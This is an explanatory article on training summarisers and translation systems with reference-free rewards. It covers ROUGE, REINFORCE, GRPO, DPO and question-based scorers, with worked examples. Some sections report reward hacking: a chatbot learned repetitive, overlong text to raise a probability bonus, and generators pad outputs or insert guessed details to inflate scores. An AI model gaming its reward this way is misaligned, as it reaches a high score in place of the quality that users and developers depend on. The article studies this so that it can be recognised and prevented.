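# Reference-free rewards for training text generators

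## What is a reference-free reward, and how does it train a text generator?

A reference-free reward is a training score for programs that rewrite text, such as summarisers, translation systems and tools that simplify prose. It is calculated from only the program's input and output, without a human-written reference answer. Developers adjust the program so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

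Text generators usually learn by imitating human-written examples. In the mid-2010s researchers began to train them on scores as well, and the early scores measured how closely an output resembled a human-written one. This requires a human-written version for every training text. And since any article has many good summaries, a good output may look quite unlike the human-written one. Researchers therefore became interested in reference-free scores, which don't need a human-written version. In their survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) list training rewards as one use for such scores, along with choosing among several outputs and cleaning training data. The danger is that training may raise the score without improving the text, most worryingly by producing smooth prose about things that aren't in the original.

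### One article and its summaries

A BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP, has won an online primary with 70% of 9,227 votes and will run for mayor of London. Boris Johnson is the current mayor, and Labour's Sadiq Khan is likely to be Goldsmith's main rival. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) show how five systems summarised the article. One produced "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election." Another began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London".

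The article is the source, x, and the summary that a system generates is the output, y. The dataset also includes one human-written summary, the reference, y*, which here is the introductory sentence that a BBC journalist wrote to go above the article. All five systems are abstractive, meaning that they generate new wording instead of copying sentences from the source, as an extractive system would.

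A scorer is any formula or model that turns these texts into a number. ROUGE, the best-known scorer for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that an output shares with the reference. The first output gets 66.7 out of 100 on the version of ROUGE that counts single words. The second gets 45.7, even though it has the man's first name, his party and the state of the election wrong. That is well above the system's average of 30.0 over the 500 articles in the study.

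Both sentences are fluent, meaning natural and grammatical, and a rater can judge that without reading the article. Readability is slightly broader and covers how well written and easy to read human raters find the text. Relevance is how well the output captures the important parts of the source. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, collected ratings from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, and several later studies did the same. But studies don't always define these terms the same way. Chen and Bansal, in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), told their raters that a relevant summary must also avoid contradictions and repetition. The "UKIP leader" sentence is about the right man and the right election, so it might score fairly well for relevance under the narrower definition, but it would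 lose marks under Chen and Bansal's.

An output is faithful if the source supports everything in it. An unfaithful output may contradict the source, as when a summary calls Goldsmith the mayor but the article describes him as a candidate. It may also add something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. One of the five systems dated the election to 2016, a year that appears nowhere in the article. The date is correct, and the journalist's reference also includes it, but it is still unfaithful because the article doesn't support it.

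Maynez and colleagues classify errors slightly differently, by where the material comes from. "Intrinsic" errors misuse material from the source, and "extrinsic" errors add material from outside it. The two classifications mostly agree. One exception is a system's description of Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate", which counts as intrinsic because every word has some basis in the article, even though the article does not contradict it.

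Three trained annotators checked each summary of the 500 articles, and the study counted a summary as unfaithful when all three marked at least one word. By this test, 73% to 79% of the summaries from each of four systems were unfaithful, as were 76.9% of the references, which journalists had written. Of the references, 73.1% added information that was not in the article (an extrinsic addition) and 7.4% misused the article's own material (an intrinsic error). The study presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. The systems made intrinsic errors more than twice as often as the journalists, in 17% to 20% of summaries, and when annotators looked up the information that the best system had added, over 90% of it was wrong. These systems date from 2020, so the figures should not be applied to current ones, but they show why faithfulness needs a definition separate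 from truth and from resemblance to a reference.

### Learning by imitation

A text generator writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be a piece of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary, given the source and the words so far. Imitation training, or maximum-likelihood training, takes a source with its reference and adjusts the generator's parameters so that each word of the reference becomes more probable, given the reference words before it. The quantity to minimise is

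L = −[log p(first reference word) + log p(second reference word) + …]

Suppose a text generator assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three words of a reference. The product of these probabilities is 0.01, so the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Doubling the last probability to 0.2 lowers the loss to about 3.9.

Training a generator to predict each next word of a human-written reference works well enough that nearly everything below starts from it. Its limits arise because during training the generator only continues human text, but in use it has to continue its own. After one odd word, it is in a position that training never covered, where a second odd word is more likely. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. An obvious repair is to feed the generator some of its own words during training,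 but this can teach it new errors if the reference remains the target. In their example, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the generator has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the generator to write "walk" again.

Paulus and colleagues add that the loss does not allow for paraphrase. It compares summaries word by word, so it treats one that gives the same facts in a different order as mostly wrong. The loss also has no separate term for faithfulness to the article. If three in four references contain something that the article does not, a generator lowers its loss by adding such material too, even though it lacks the journalist's knowledge.

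### Learning from a score

In training by reward, the generator writes a whole output, a reward function scores it, and an update makes that output more or less likely depending on the score. This is reinforcement learning in which each word choice is an action and a single reward comes at the end.

The procedure is roundabout because ordinary training relies on measuring how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly, and a score such as ROUGE doesn't provide this. A tiny change in a parameter either leaves the chosen words the same or swaps one for another, so the score doesn't change smoothly. The REINFORCE algorithm, from 1992, avoids this problem by sampling an output according to the generator's own probabilities. It computes the direction in parameter space that would make this output more probable, then takes a step in that direction, with a size proportional to the reward.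 Averaged over many samples, these steps raise the expected reward. Because REINFORCE uses only the number the scorer returns, the scorer can be a black box.

Raw REINFORCE is very noisy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every sampled output is made more likely, even the bad ones, and only the differences between many updates carry any information. Subtracting a baseline, b, from the reward reduces this noise. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) explain in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* why this doesn't change the average step. On average, the baseline contributes b times the gradient of the sum of the probabilities of all possible outputs. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is 0. This holds provided that b does not depend on the sampled output.

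For the baseline they chose the reward of the generator's own greedy output, the one it writes by taking the most probable word at every step. In the notation that Paulus and colleagues used when they brought the method to long summaries, the self-critical loss is

L = (r(greedy) − r(sample)) × log p(sample)

where log p(sample) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the sample's words.

Take a greedy summary with a reward of 0.40 and a sampled one with 0.55. The bracket is 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15. Say the log-probability of the sample is −20, an ordinary value for a sentence. Then L = −0.15 × −20 = 3.0. Training lowers L, and the way to lower it is to move the log-probability towards zero: at −18 the loss is 2.7. The better summary has become more likely. Had the sample scored 0.30, the bracket would be +0.10 and the loss −2.0, and training would push the log-probability further down, to −22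 for a loss of −2.2, say. With equal rewards the bracket is zero and nothing changes. (Papers differ in how they print this. Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, have the bracket the other way round, which would make good samples rarer if one minimised it as it stands. It is presumably a slip.)

Every word of the sample gets the same weight of 0.15. If the sampled summary beat the greedy one because it covered the vote count, but also wrongly called the winner Nigel, then training makes both the vote count and "Nigel" more likely. Only other samples with the right name and a higher reward can undo this, and they will get that higher reward only if the scorer is sensitive to names.

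Reward training rarely starts with an untrained model. Ranzato and colleagues point out that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000ᵀ sentences of length T, or 10⁴⁰ for ten words. A generator that samples words at random will almost never produce a sentence that earns a reward. Ranzato's team therefore started with a model trained by imitation and gradually moved it to reward training. Rennie and colleagues also started with an imitation-trained model.

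Paulus and colleagues kept the imitation loss in play throughout, with the mixture

L(mixed) = γ × L(reward) + (1 − γ) × L(imitation)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Their reason was that a score can rise with no gain in readability, and that the imitation part, which is a language model after all, would hold the output to natural prose. Jiang and Bansal (2018), in *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory*, adopted the same mixture because reward alone had led to summaries that scored well and were not fluent.

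### The methods in use now

Other samples can replace the greedy output as the baseline. In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) sampled five captions per image and compared each caption's reward with the average reward of the other four. This removed the need for a separate greedy run and gave a small but consistent gain, with the score on the training metric rising from 127.3 to 127.9 on average across five starting models. The comparison group has to be large enough, though, because using only one other sample as the baseline gave slightly worse results than using the greedy output.

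Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many of the studies of 2025 and 2026 use, takes this one step further. For each source it samples a group of outputs, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) gives the formula for a summariser:

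advantage of output i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The advantage, with its sign reversed, replaces the bracket in the self-critical loss. Four summaries with rewards of 0.55, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.094, so their advantages are 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. The method also limits how much one round of updates can gain from changing an output's probability. Groups are typically small. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) used eight samples per article to train its news summariser.

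The division usually gets too little scrutiny. Rewards of 0.415, 0.400, 0.395 and 0.390 yield the same advantages as the set above, although the gaps are a tenth of the size. If a scorer's small differences are mostly noise, GRPO will enlarge the noise. This matters less for the tasks GRPO was first applied to, where, as *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) notes, a rule could settle whether an answer was correct. It matters more for summaries, because their quality varies by degree.

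GRPO normally comes with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, multiplied by a constant β: on average over the current generator's outputs, how much larger is the log-probability of an output now than it was at the start? An output that has become four times as likely contributes ln 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1 that costs 0.14, which nearly cancels the reward margin of 0.15 in the earlier example. The penalty does roughly the job of the imitation term in the older mixture, without needing references. It is the usual guard against overoptimisation, where continued training raises the reward while true quality falls. But it measures distance only, and a drift towards better summaries costs as much as an equal drift towards worse ones. (The papers call the frozen starting model the "reference model". It is a model,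 and has nothing to do with human-written references.)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs. The scorer rates several outputs for the same source, and a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring one make a pair. The generator then trains on a fixed collection of pairs, much as in imitation training. For each pair the loss is

L = −log σ(β × [gain of the better output − gain of the worse output])

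Here the gain is the rise in an output's log-probability since the start of training, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Before training, both gains are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the better output four times as likely and the worse one half as likely, the difference in brackets is 2.08 and, with β at 0.1, the loss is 0.59. The formula includes the starting model, so it also restrains drift from that model. Standard DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair scored 0.55 and 0.40 counts as much as one scored 0.55 and 0.54, unless the developer discards close pairs.

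A scorer can also be used without training the generator. Best-of-n selection draws n outputs, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Maynez and colleagues did something similar with an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text logically supports another. They used it to choose among the summaries of four systems. The share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, against 26.9% for the best single system, but the single-word ROUGE score fell from 38.4 to 35.9.

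Selection requires generating n outputs for every summary used, whereas training is done once. Selection is also limited to what the generator already produces. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) compares the two methods on BBC articles, using agreement among a generator's own samples as the criterion. For a Llama model, picking the most agreed-on sample left the ROUGE score unchanged at 0.361, while training with GRPO towards such agreement raised it to 0.419. For a Mistral model, the two methods scored about the same, with 0.245 for selection and 0.243 for training, up from a base of 0.230. ROUGE measures resemblance to the journalist's sentence, so these scores don't show whether the summaries became more faithful to the articles. They do suggest that, for some models at least, training can reach summaries that selection cannot.

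### How free of references?

A reference-based reward is a function r(x, y, y*), though many such scorers ignore the source x and compare the output y only with the reference y*. A reference-free reward is a function r(x, y). Some reference-free scorers also ignore the source; a fluency score, for example, needs only y. In translation, scoring from only the source and the translation is called quality estimation. All the training methods above accept either kind of reward because they use only its numerical value.

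The definition covers only the moment of scoring. Human-written outputs and human judgements can be used earlier, and usually are. For example, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) use "unsupervised" to mean reference-free in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. Their scorer generates questions from the article and checks whether a question-answering model can answer them from the summary, which requires no reference. But they first trained the generator to imitate news summaries, and imitation kept half the weight in the mixed loss. In the main experiments, the reward combined the two question-based scores with ROUGE-L, which compares the output with the reference. The weights of the three parts came from a regression on human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected.

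Trained scorers rely on human work through their training data. Ito and colleagues describe two main ways to train one. A model can learn to predict the ratings that people gave to earlier outputs, or it can learn to predict what a reference-based score would have been, using data where references exist. In both cases the finished scorer takes only the source and the output. Ito and colleagues note that the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that shaped many chat assistants, are basically of the first kind.

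Fu and colleagues use a reward that is reference-based in two ways. It includes ROUGE-L, which compares the generated summary with a reference, and the training procedure keeps resetting the weights of the reward's components so that references score better than the generator's own summaries. Some components, such as the summary's word overlap with the article, need only the source and the output.

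| Reward | Input at scoring time | Human material that came in elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L in Paulus and colleagues | Output, reference | References, through the imitation part of the mixed loss |
| Weighted sum in Fu and colleagues | Source, output, reference | References, which also set the weights |
| Scialom and colleagues, articles with a reference | Source, output, reference | References for imitation; human ratings for the weights |
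| Scialom and colleagues, articles without one | Source, output | The same |
| Model trained to predict reference-based scores | Source, output | References, from which its training scores came |
| Model trained on human ratings | Source, output | Ratings of earlier outputs |
| Entailment model in Maynez and colleagues | Source, output | Sentence pairs that people had labelled for another purpose |

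Ito and colleagues conclude that the reference-free approach is "by no means cost-free", and the last column supports this. But building a scorer requires ratings or references only once, while a reference-based reward needs another reference for each new article in the training set. Scialom and colleagues took advantage of this difference in some of their runs, where half the training texts had no summary that the system could see. These texts were social media posts in one run and news articles in others. Their reward consisted of the question-based scores alone. To keep the balance over the whole run, Scialom and colleagues doubled the weight of ROUGE-L for texts that had a reference.

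## What does a human reference give a reward, and what does it cost?

Scialom and colleagues had a reward that needed no reference, yet they kept ROUGE for every text that had a reference. A human-written summary contains information that is hard to get from the source alone, especially about what to leave out. But it is expensive, there is usually only one per text, and the standard way of comparing an output with it is crude.

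### ROUGE as a reward

ROUGE-1, the simplest version, compares single words. Recall is the share of the reference's words that turn up in the output, precision is the share of the output's words that turn up in the reference, and the F-score combines the two:

F = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference)

ROUGE-2 applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

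Suppose the reference for the Goldsmith article is "Zac Goldsmith will run for mayor of London", and a generator produces these two sentences:

- "The Conservatives have picked Goldsmith as their candidate to succeed Boris Johnson."
- "Zac Goldsmith will not run for mayor of London."

The sentence about the Conservatives is a good paraphrase, but it shares only one of its 12 words with the eight-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 1 / (12 + 8) = 0.10. The sentence with "not" is false, but it shares eight of its nine words and scores 2 × 8 / (9 + 8) = 0.94. ROUGE-L gives the same scores, and ROUGE-2 gives 0 and 0.80. If the false sentence is the greedy output and the paraphrase is the sample, the bracket in the self-critical loss is 0.94 − 0.10 = 0.84, and training makes the paraphrase less likely. The example is contrived, but *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*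 (2022) cites a similar observation that summarisers' output can contain a lot of unsupported material and still get a high ROUGE score.

A reference can also dictate the structure of a summary. Chen and Bansal's summariser picks sentences from the article one at a time and rewrites them. As Böhm, Gao and colleagues explain in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), its reward after each pick is the ROUGE-L score between the new sentence and the corresponding sentence of the reference. If the summary has more sentences than the reference, the extra ones earn zero. At the end, the summariser also receives the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary. So a summary with the right facts in a different order loses reward at almost every step.

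Böhm and colleagues also cite evidence that ROUGE F-scores rise with summary length between 50 and 110 words. They found redundant sentences in six of 20 summaries from Chen and Bansal's system, which used ROUGE-L as the reward, compared with two of 20 when the reward was learned from human ratings.

### Agreement with human ratings

ROUGE is fairly good at ranking whole systems, because averaging over many articles cancels much of the error. But training updates depend on differences between summaries of the same article, which are harder to measure.

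Böhm and colleagues tested this on 500 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. Each article had four summaries from automatic systems, plus the reference. Five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each of the 2,500 summaries on a three-point scale from −1 to 1. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and the average rating was 0.29, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The best of the twelve reference-based scores in the study reached only 0.33. It compared numerical representations of the two texts (embeddings), which should tolerate paraphrase better.

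The study also measured how well each score identified good summaries, defined as those with an average rating of at least 0.5 and a place in the top two of their five. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 marked as good met this definition, and ROUGE-1 identified 43% of those that did. Ties aside, at most two summaries in five can be good, so random picks would be right up to 40% of the time. ROUGE-1 may therefore have been little better than chance, depending on how many summaries were rated below 0.5. The five summaries include the reference, which matches itself perfectly, so the figures depend partly on how much the raters liked the references.

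### The price of references, and their flaws

The CNN/DailyMail training set has about 287,000 articles with summaries. At ten minutes each, writing that many summaries would take some 48,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work. Journalists often write summaries of news anyway, such as the BBC's introductory sentences, but for contracts or patient records, a developer would probably have to pay someone to write them. Böhm and colleagues trained their scorer on ratings of only 2,500 summaries, less than 1% of the number in CNN/DailyMail.

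Most large datasets have one reference per text, so a summary that picks different but equally defensible facts scores lower. The reference may also be unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported material in about three quarters of the BBC references, and such material biases ROUGE toward outputs that include guesses. For example, if the reference reads "Zac Goldsmith will run for mayor of London in 2016" and the article gives no year, an output that stops at "London" scores 2 × 8 / (8 + 10) = 0.89. Adding the correct guess "in 2016" raises the score to 1. Adding the wrong guess "in 2015" gives 2 × 9 / (10 + 10) = 0.90, still slightly more than leaving out the date, because the word "in" matches.

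Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the unsupported material summarisers add is true, and argue that it can give readers useful background. Maynez and colleagues, however, found that over 90% of their best system's additions were wrong. Cao and colleagues concentrate on names and other entities, which may explain part of the difference.

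### What a reference adds

A news article contains dozens of facts, and a one-sentence summary leaves out nearly all of them. Choosing which facts to keep requires a judgement about what matters to readers, and a human reference records one person's choice. Researchers still use references to check that choice when they evaluate summaries. *SAW* (2026), a study of how to balance several rewards during training, uses a language model to grade summaries of Reddit posts. The model is given both the post and a human summary, and a summary with no factual errors still loses marks if it omits a detail that the human summary includes.

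A reference also comes from outside the system, which matters most when the alternative is a model rating its own output. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* trained a Llama model to summarize BBC articles, using the model's own ratings of its summaries for faithfulness, coverage, conciseness and fluency as the reward. Its ROUGE score fell from 0.36 to 0.25, whereas training on random numbers lowered it only to 0.33. A lower ROUGE score alone isn't proof that the summaries got worse, but self-rating was also fragile in translation, where a different judging prompt cut the average quality score from 0.707 to 0.465. References are not the only remedy, since the same model's ROUGE score rose when training instead rewarded agreement among its own samples.

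The remaining argument for a reference is that fluent invention doesn't easily match it. An invented name or number makes the output longer without adding a word shared with the reference, so the score falls. This protection is weak because the size of the drop doesn't depend on how serious the error is. In the Goldsmith example, the word "not" reversed the meaning but lowered the score by only 0.06.

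Without a fixed text to match, though, training can go much further wrong. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a chatbot whose reward included a bonus for text that a frozen model found probable. Predictable text is often fluent, but it can also be repetitive, and the chatbot learned to repeat itself. During training, the typical probability per token rose from about 0.22 to 0.51, while a quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Average length more than tripled, from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences dropped from 71% to 18%.

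### The probability of a reference as a reward

Probability is much safer as a reward if the text in question is the reference, because the generator can't change that text. This works for models that write out some reasoning, z, before they answer. The method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) discards the answer that the model would have given, puts the reference answer in its place and uses its probability as the reward:

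r = p(y* | x, z)

The usual alternative is exact matching, which gives 1 if the model's answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. If the model has a 30% chance of writing the reference answer after a given piece of reasoning, exact matching gives an average reward of 0.3 over many attempts. The probability method gives 0.3 directly, with less noise. The two methods have the same objective as long as only one answer is correct.

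Paraphrase remains a problem for rewards based on the probability of the reference answer. Suppose the reference has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, because it would have used a synonym for the last one. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.20, whereas the simple average is 0.60. *RLPR* (2025) uses the simple average so that one unlikely token lowers the reward less. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, a correct answer gets a higher RLPR score than an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model that checks answers and 61% for a set of rules. However, the review also reports that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. This weakness would presumably be worse for summaries, which have far more acceptable wordings than the short answers these methods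 suit.

### BLEU against reward models

Word overlap has come back into use with large language models. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow general instructions using BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words occur in a reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. When there are several references, a match with any of them counts.

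The study began with about 900 pairs of chatbot answers, each with a user's choice between the two. BLEU matched the user's choice just over 72% of the time with one reference from a strong language model, and 74.2% of the time with five references. Two reward models, trained on human preferences and using no reference, matched it 76.7% and 77.6% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the higher figure as 75.6%.) Always choosing the longer answer matched it 65.1% of the time. Reference quality mattered a great deal, as BLEU matched the user's choice only 60.9% of the time with references from a very small model.

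The difference in units exaggerates how much better this is than Böhm and colleagues' correlation of 0.29. Two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.3 put a random pair of texts in the same order about 60% of the time. The remaining gap may come from better references, or from chatbot answers that differed more in quality than the news summaries did.

Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using either BLEU or the smaller reward model. These are the averages over four benchmarks, with a language model as the judge:

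| Model | Before training | Imitation of references | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came close to the reward model and was up to 48 times faster to compute. For Llama, plain imitation beat both. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of outputs without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's output at least as good in 67.5% of cases. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the output of the model trained with the reward model in the remaining 47.5%.

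The results on factual accuracy support the argument about invention. On an automatic fact-checking score, the BLEU-trained model beat the one trained with the reward model on two of three question sets and tied with it on the third. One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. When asked for the world's population in 2000, one chatbot gave the same figure as the reference, 6.1 billion, which counted toward its overlap with the reference. Its answer got a BLEU score of 0.18, while another answer scored 0.10.

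These results are weaker evidence about human references than they might seem. People wrote only 45% of the references in the main training runs, and language models wrote the rest. The tasks also involved following general instructions rather than summarizing a source.

### Judges with and without a reference

A language model can also act as the judge and consult a reference while it compares outputs, so a good paraphrase need not be penalized. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven judges on five sets of human preferences, mostly with synthetic references. Average accuracy was 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with one. On the summarization set, it rose from 71.0% to 74.5%. Older prompts that supplied a reference but said little about how to use it raised accuracy by only about two points. Weaker judges benefited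 most. Llama 3 8B rose from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

The same study compared several scorers as training rewards. A Llama and a Qwen model first imitated 60,000 synthetic references, which cost about $40 to generate. Each model then wrote five answers to every instruction, a scorer chose the best and the worst, and DPO trained the model on these pairs. The table gives results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. BERTScore uses embeddings to measure an answer's similarity to the reference, and ArmoRM is a reward model trained on preference data.

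| Scorer | Uses a reference? | Llama (AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard) | Qwen (AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | – | 53.9 / 42.2 | 48.8 / 56.5 |
| ROUGE | Yes | 56.4 / 52.1 | 50.9 / 67.4 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 58.8 / 53.0 | 55.3 / 64.5 |
| The model as its own judge | No | 67.5 / 53.8 | 65.1 / 71.8 |
| The model as its own judge | Yes | 73.1 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | No | 73.9 / 58.6 | 66.8 / 72.2 |

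The reference adds between 2.3 and 5.6 points when the model judges itself. But ROUGE, which also has the reference, does worse in every column than the judge without one, so how a scorer uses the reference evidently matters more than whether it has one. ArmoRM does about as well as the judge with a reference, which suggests that a reference and a scorer's training data can substitute for each other as sources of outside information. Every model in the lower five rows had already imitated the references, however, so even the "No" rows benefited from them. And since the benchmarks rely on language-model judges, their scores may reflect some of the same preferences as the judges used in training.

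In medicine, the reference made a larger difference. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a Qwen model on about 3,500 health questions and tested it on 1,000 others against criteria that physicians had written. With a judge's rating from 1 to 10 as the reward, the model scored 23.9% when the judge had no reference and 31.7% when it had one. The study also had the judge mark answers against rubrics, which are checklists of 7 to 20 points that a language model writes for each question. The Qwen model then scored 32.0% when the rubrics were written without a reference and 35.9% when they were written with one.

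So a checklist alone did about as well as a reference alone, though the test consists of checklists and may favour models trained on them. The method behind the 35.9% result is only partly reference-free. Its judge needs only the question, the answer and the checklist to score, but the checklist contains much of the reference's content.

### Mixing the two

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, compared the two kinds of reward in translation, along with their sum. One reward was BLEU against a human translation. The other was COMETKiwi, a quality-estimation model, which needs no reference. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model translating from English to Chinese:

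| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| BLEU + COMETKiwi | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

XCOMET is the most informative column because it played no part in training. It is a learned score that uses a reference, yet the model trained without one scores about nine points higher on it than the model trained on BLEU. From Chinese to English, training on BLEU lowered the XCOMET score from 85.0 to 82.1, while the other two rewards raised it to about 86. However, XCOMET and COMETKiwi are closely related and may miss the same errors, and the study had no human raters.

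The sum kept the whole gain in BLEU and about 70% of the gain in COMETKiwi, perhaps because BLEU scores varied more. If BLEU varies by 0.20 within a GRPO group of eight translations and COMETKiwi by 0.05, BLEU largely determines which translations become more likely, even though the two have equal weight. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by putting BLEU and a reward model's scores on the same scale before averaging them. The average agreed with human choices more often than either score alone, although they did not report training a model on it.

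A mixture can also use different rewards for different types of question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a system that checks responses to closed questions against a known answer and scores responses to open-ended ones with a rubric. The combination did better than either reward alone.

### The trade-offs

A developer's choice between reference-based and reference-free rewards depends largely on whether good references already exist for the task and how far the reference-free scorer can be trusted on it.

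| | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One reference per training text, which is expensive from people and cheap from a language model. BLEU and ROUGE then cost very little to run. | No references, but often human ratings to train the scorer, and usually a model to run on every output. |
| New domains | Each domain needs new references. | Source texts are enough, but the scorer may be less reliable on unfamiliar material. |
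| What it can detect | Omission of content that the reference's author chose, and facts that differ from the reference. Word overlap misses good paraphrases. | Good wording that no reference contains, and errors against the source if the scorer checks for them. It has no record of what a human would have included. |
| How a generator can game it | Extra length, stock phrases, and guesses at details that references often contain. | Whatever the scorer happens to favour, such as long and repetitive text when the reward is probability. |

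## How can a text be scored against its source without any human judgement of quality?

There are four ways to score a text without a reference or human ratings of outputs. A question-answering model can check whether the output contains facts from the source. Another model can use the output to restore words missing from the source. A language model can calculate how probable the text is, with or without the source. Simple formulas can score the text by its syllable counts, sentence lengths and uncommon words. The models used in the first three methods still learned from text written by people.

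### Questions from the source

Scialom and colleagues started from the idea that a good summary should answer the most relevant questions about an article. An earlier version of the method took its questions from a human-written summary. Theirs takes them from the article itself, in four steps:

1. Find the named entities in the article, such as people, places and organisations.
2. For each one, copy the sentence it appears in and blank out the name. This is the question, and the missing name is the right answer.
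3. Give a question-answering model the question and the summary, but not the article, and let it pick an answer from the summary.
4. Compare its answers with the right ones and average over all the questions.

Suppose the Goldsmith article contains the sentence "Zac Goldsmith will run for mayor of London". One question is "____ will run for mayor of London". The model might answer "Nigel Goldsmith" from the summary that began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The F1 score measures the word overlap between this answer and the correct one, "Zac Goldsmith", with the same formula as ROUGE-1. The wrong name scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5 because the two answers share the word "Goldsmith".

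The confidence score is the probability that the question-answering model assigns to the right answer, whether or not it picks that answer. If the right answer gets 0.4 and a completely different one gets 0.5, F1 is 0 but confidence is 0.4. Confidence can therefore distinguish a summary that nearly answers a question from one that doesn't come close, and training depends on such small differences.

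Scialom and colleagues compared these scores with Paulus and colleagues' ratings of news summaries from three systems. The table gives rank correlations:

| Score | Uses a reference? | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| F1, questions from the reference | Yes | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Confidence, questions from the reference | Yes | 0.19 | 0.23 |
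| F1, questions from the article | No | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Confidence, questions from the article | No | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Probability under a language model | No | 0.21 | 0.08 |

None of these correlations is high, but confidence with questions from the article correlated most strongly with both ratings. The paper claims the same for F1, although F1's correlation with readability, 0.08, is lower than that of any version of ROUGE. The sample was also small, and the paper gives its size as 100 articles in one place and 50 in another.

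The readability and relevance ratings correlated with each other at 0.77, so a score that tracked only readability would also correlate with relevance. Confidence correlated with readability at 0.33, which alone would give a correlation with relevance of about 0.33 × 0.77 = 0.25, most of the actual 0.31. By this rough estimate, confidence mainly reflects clear writing, perhaps because the question-answering model learned from well-formed text and does worse on garbled text. The same calculation for F1 gives only 0.06, against an actual 0.20, so F1 seems to carry more information about content.

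The combined reward that Scialom and colleagues used in their main experiments was

0.8576 × ROUGE-L + 2.274 × confidence + 0.6413 × F1

The weights were chosen to predict the geometric mean of readability and relevance, which favours summaries that do reasonably well on both. A summary rated 9 and 4 has a geometric mean of 6 but a simple average of 6.5.

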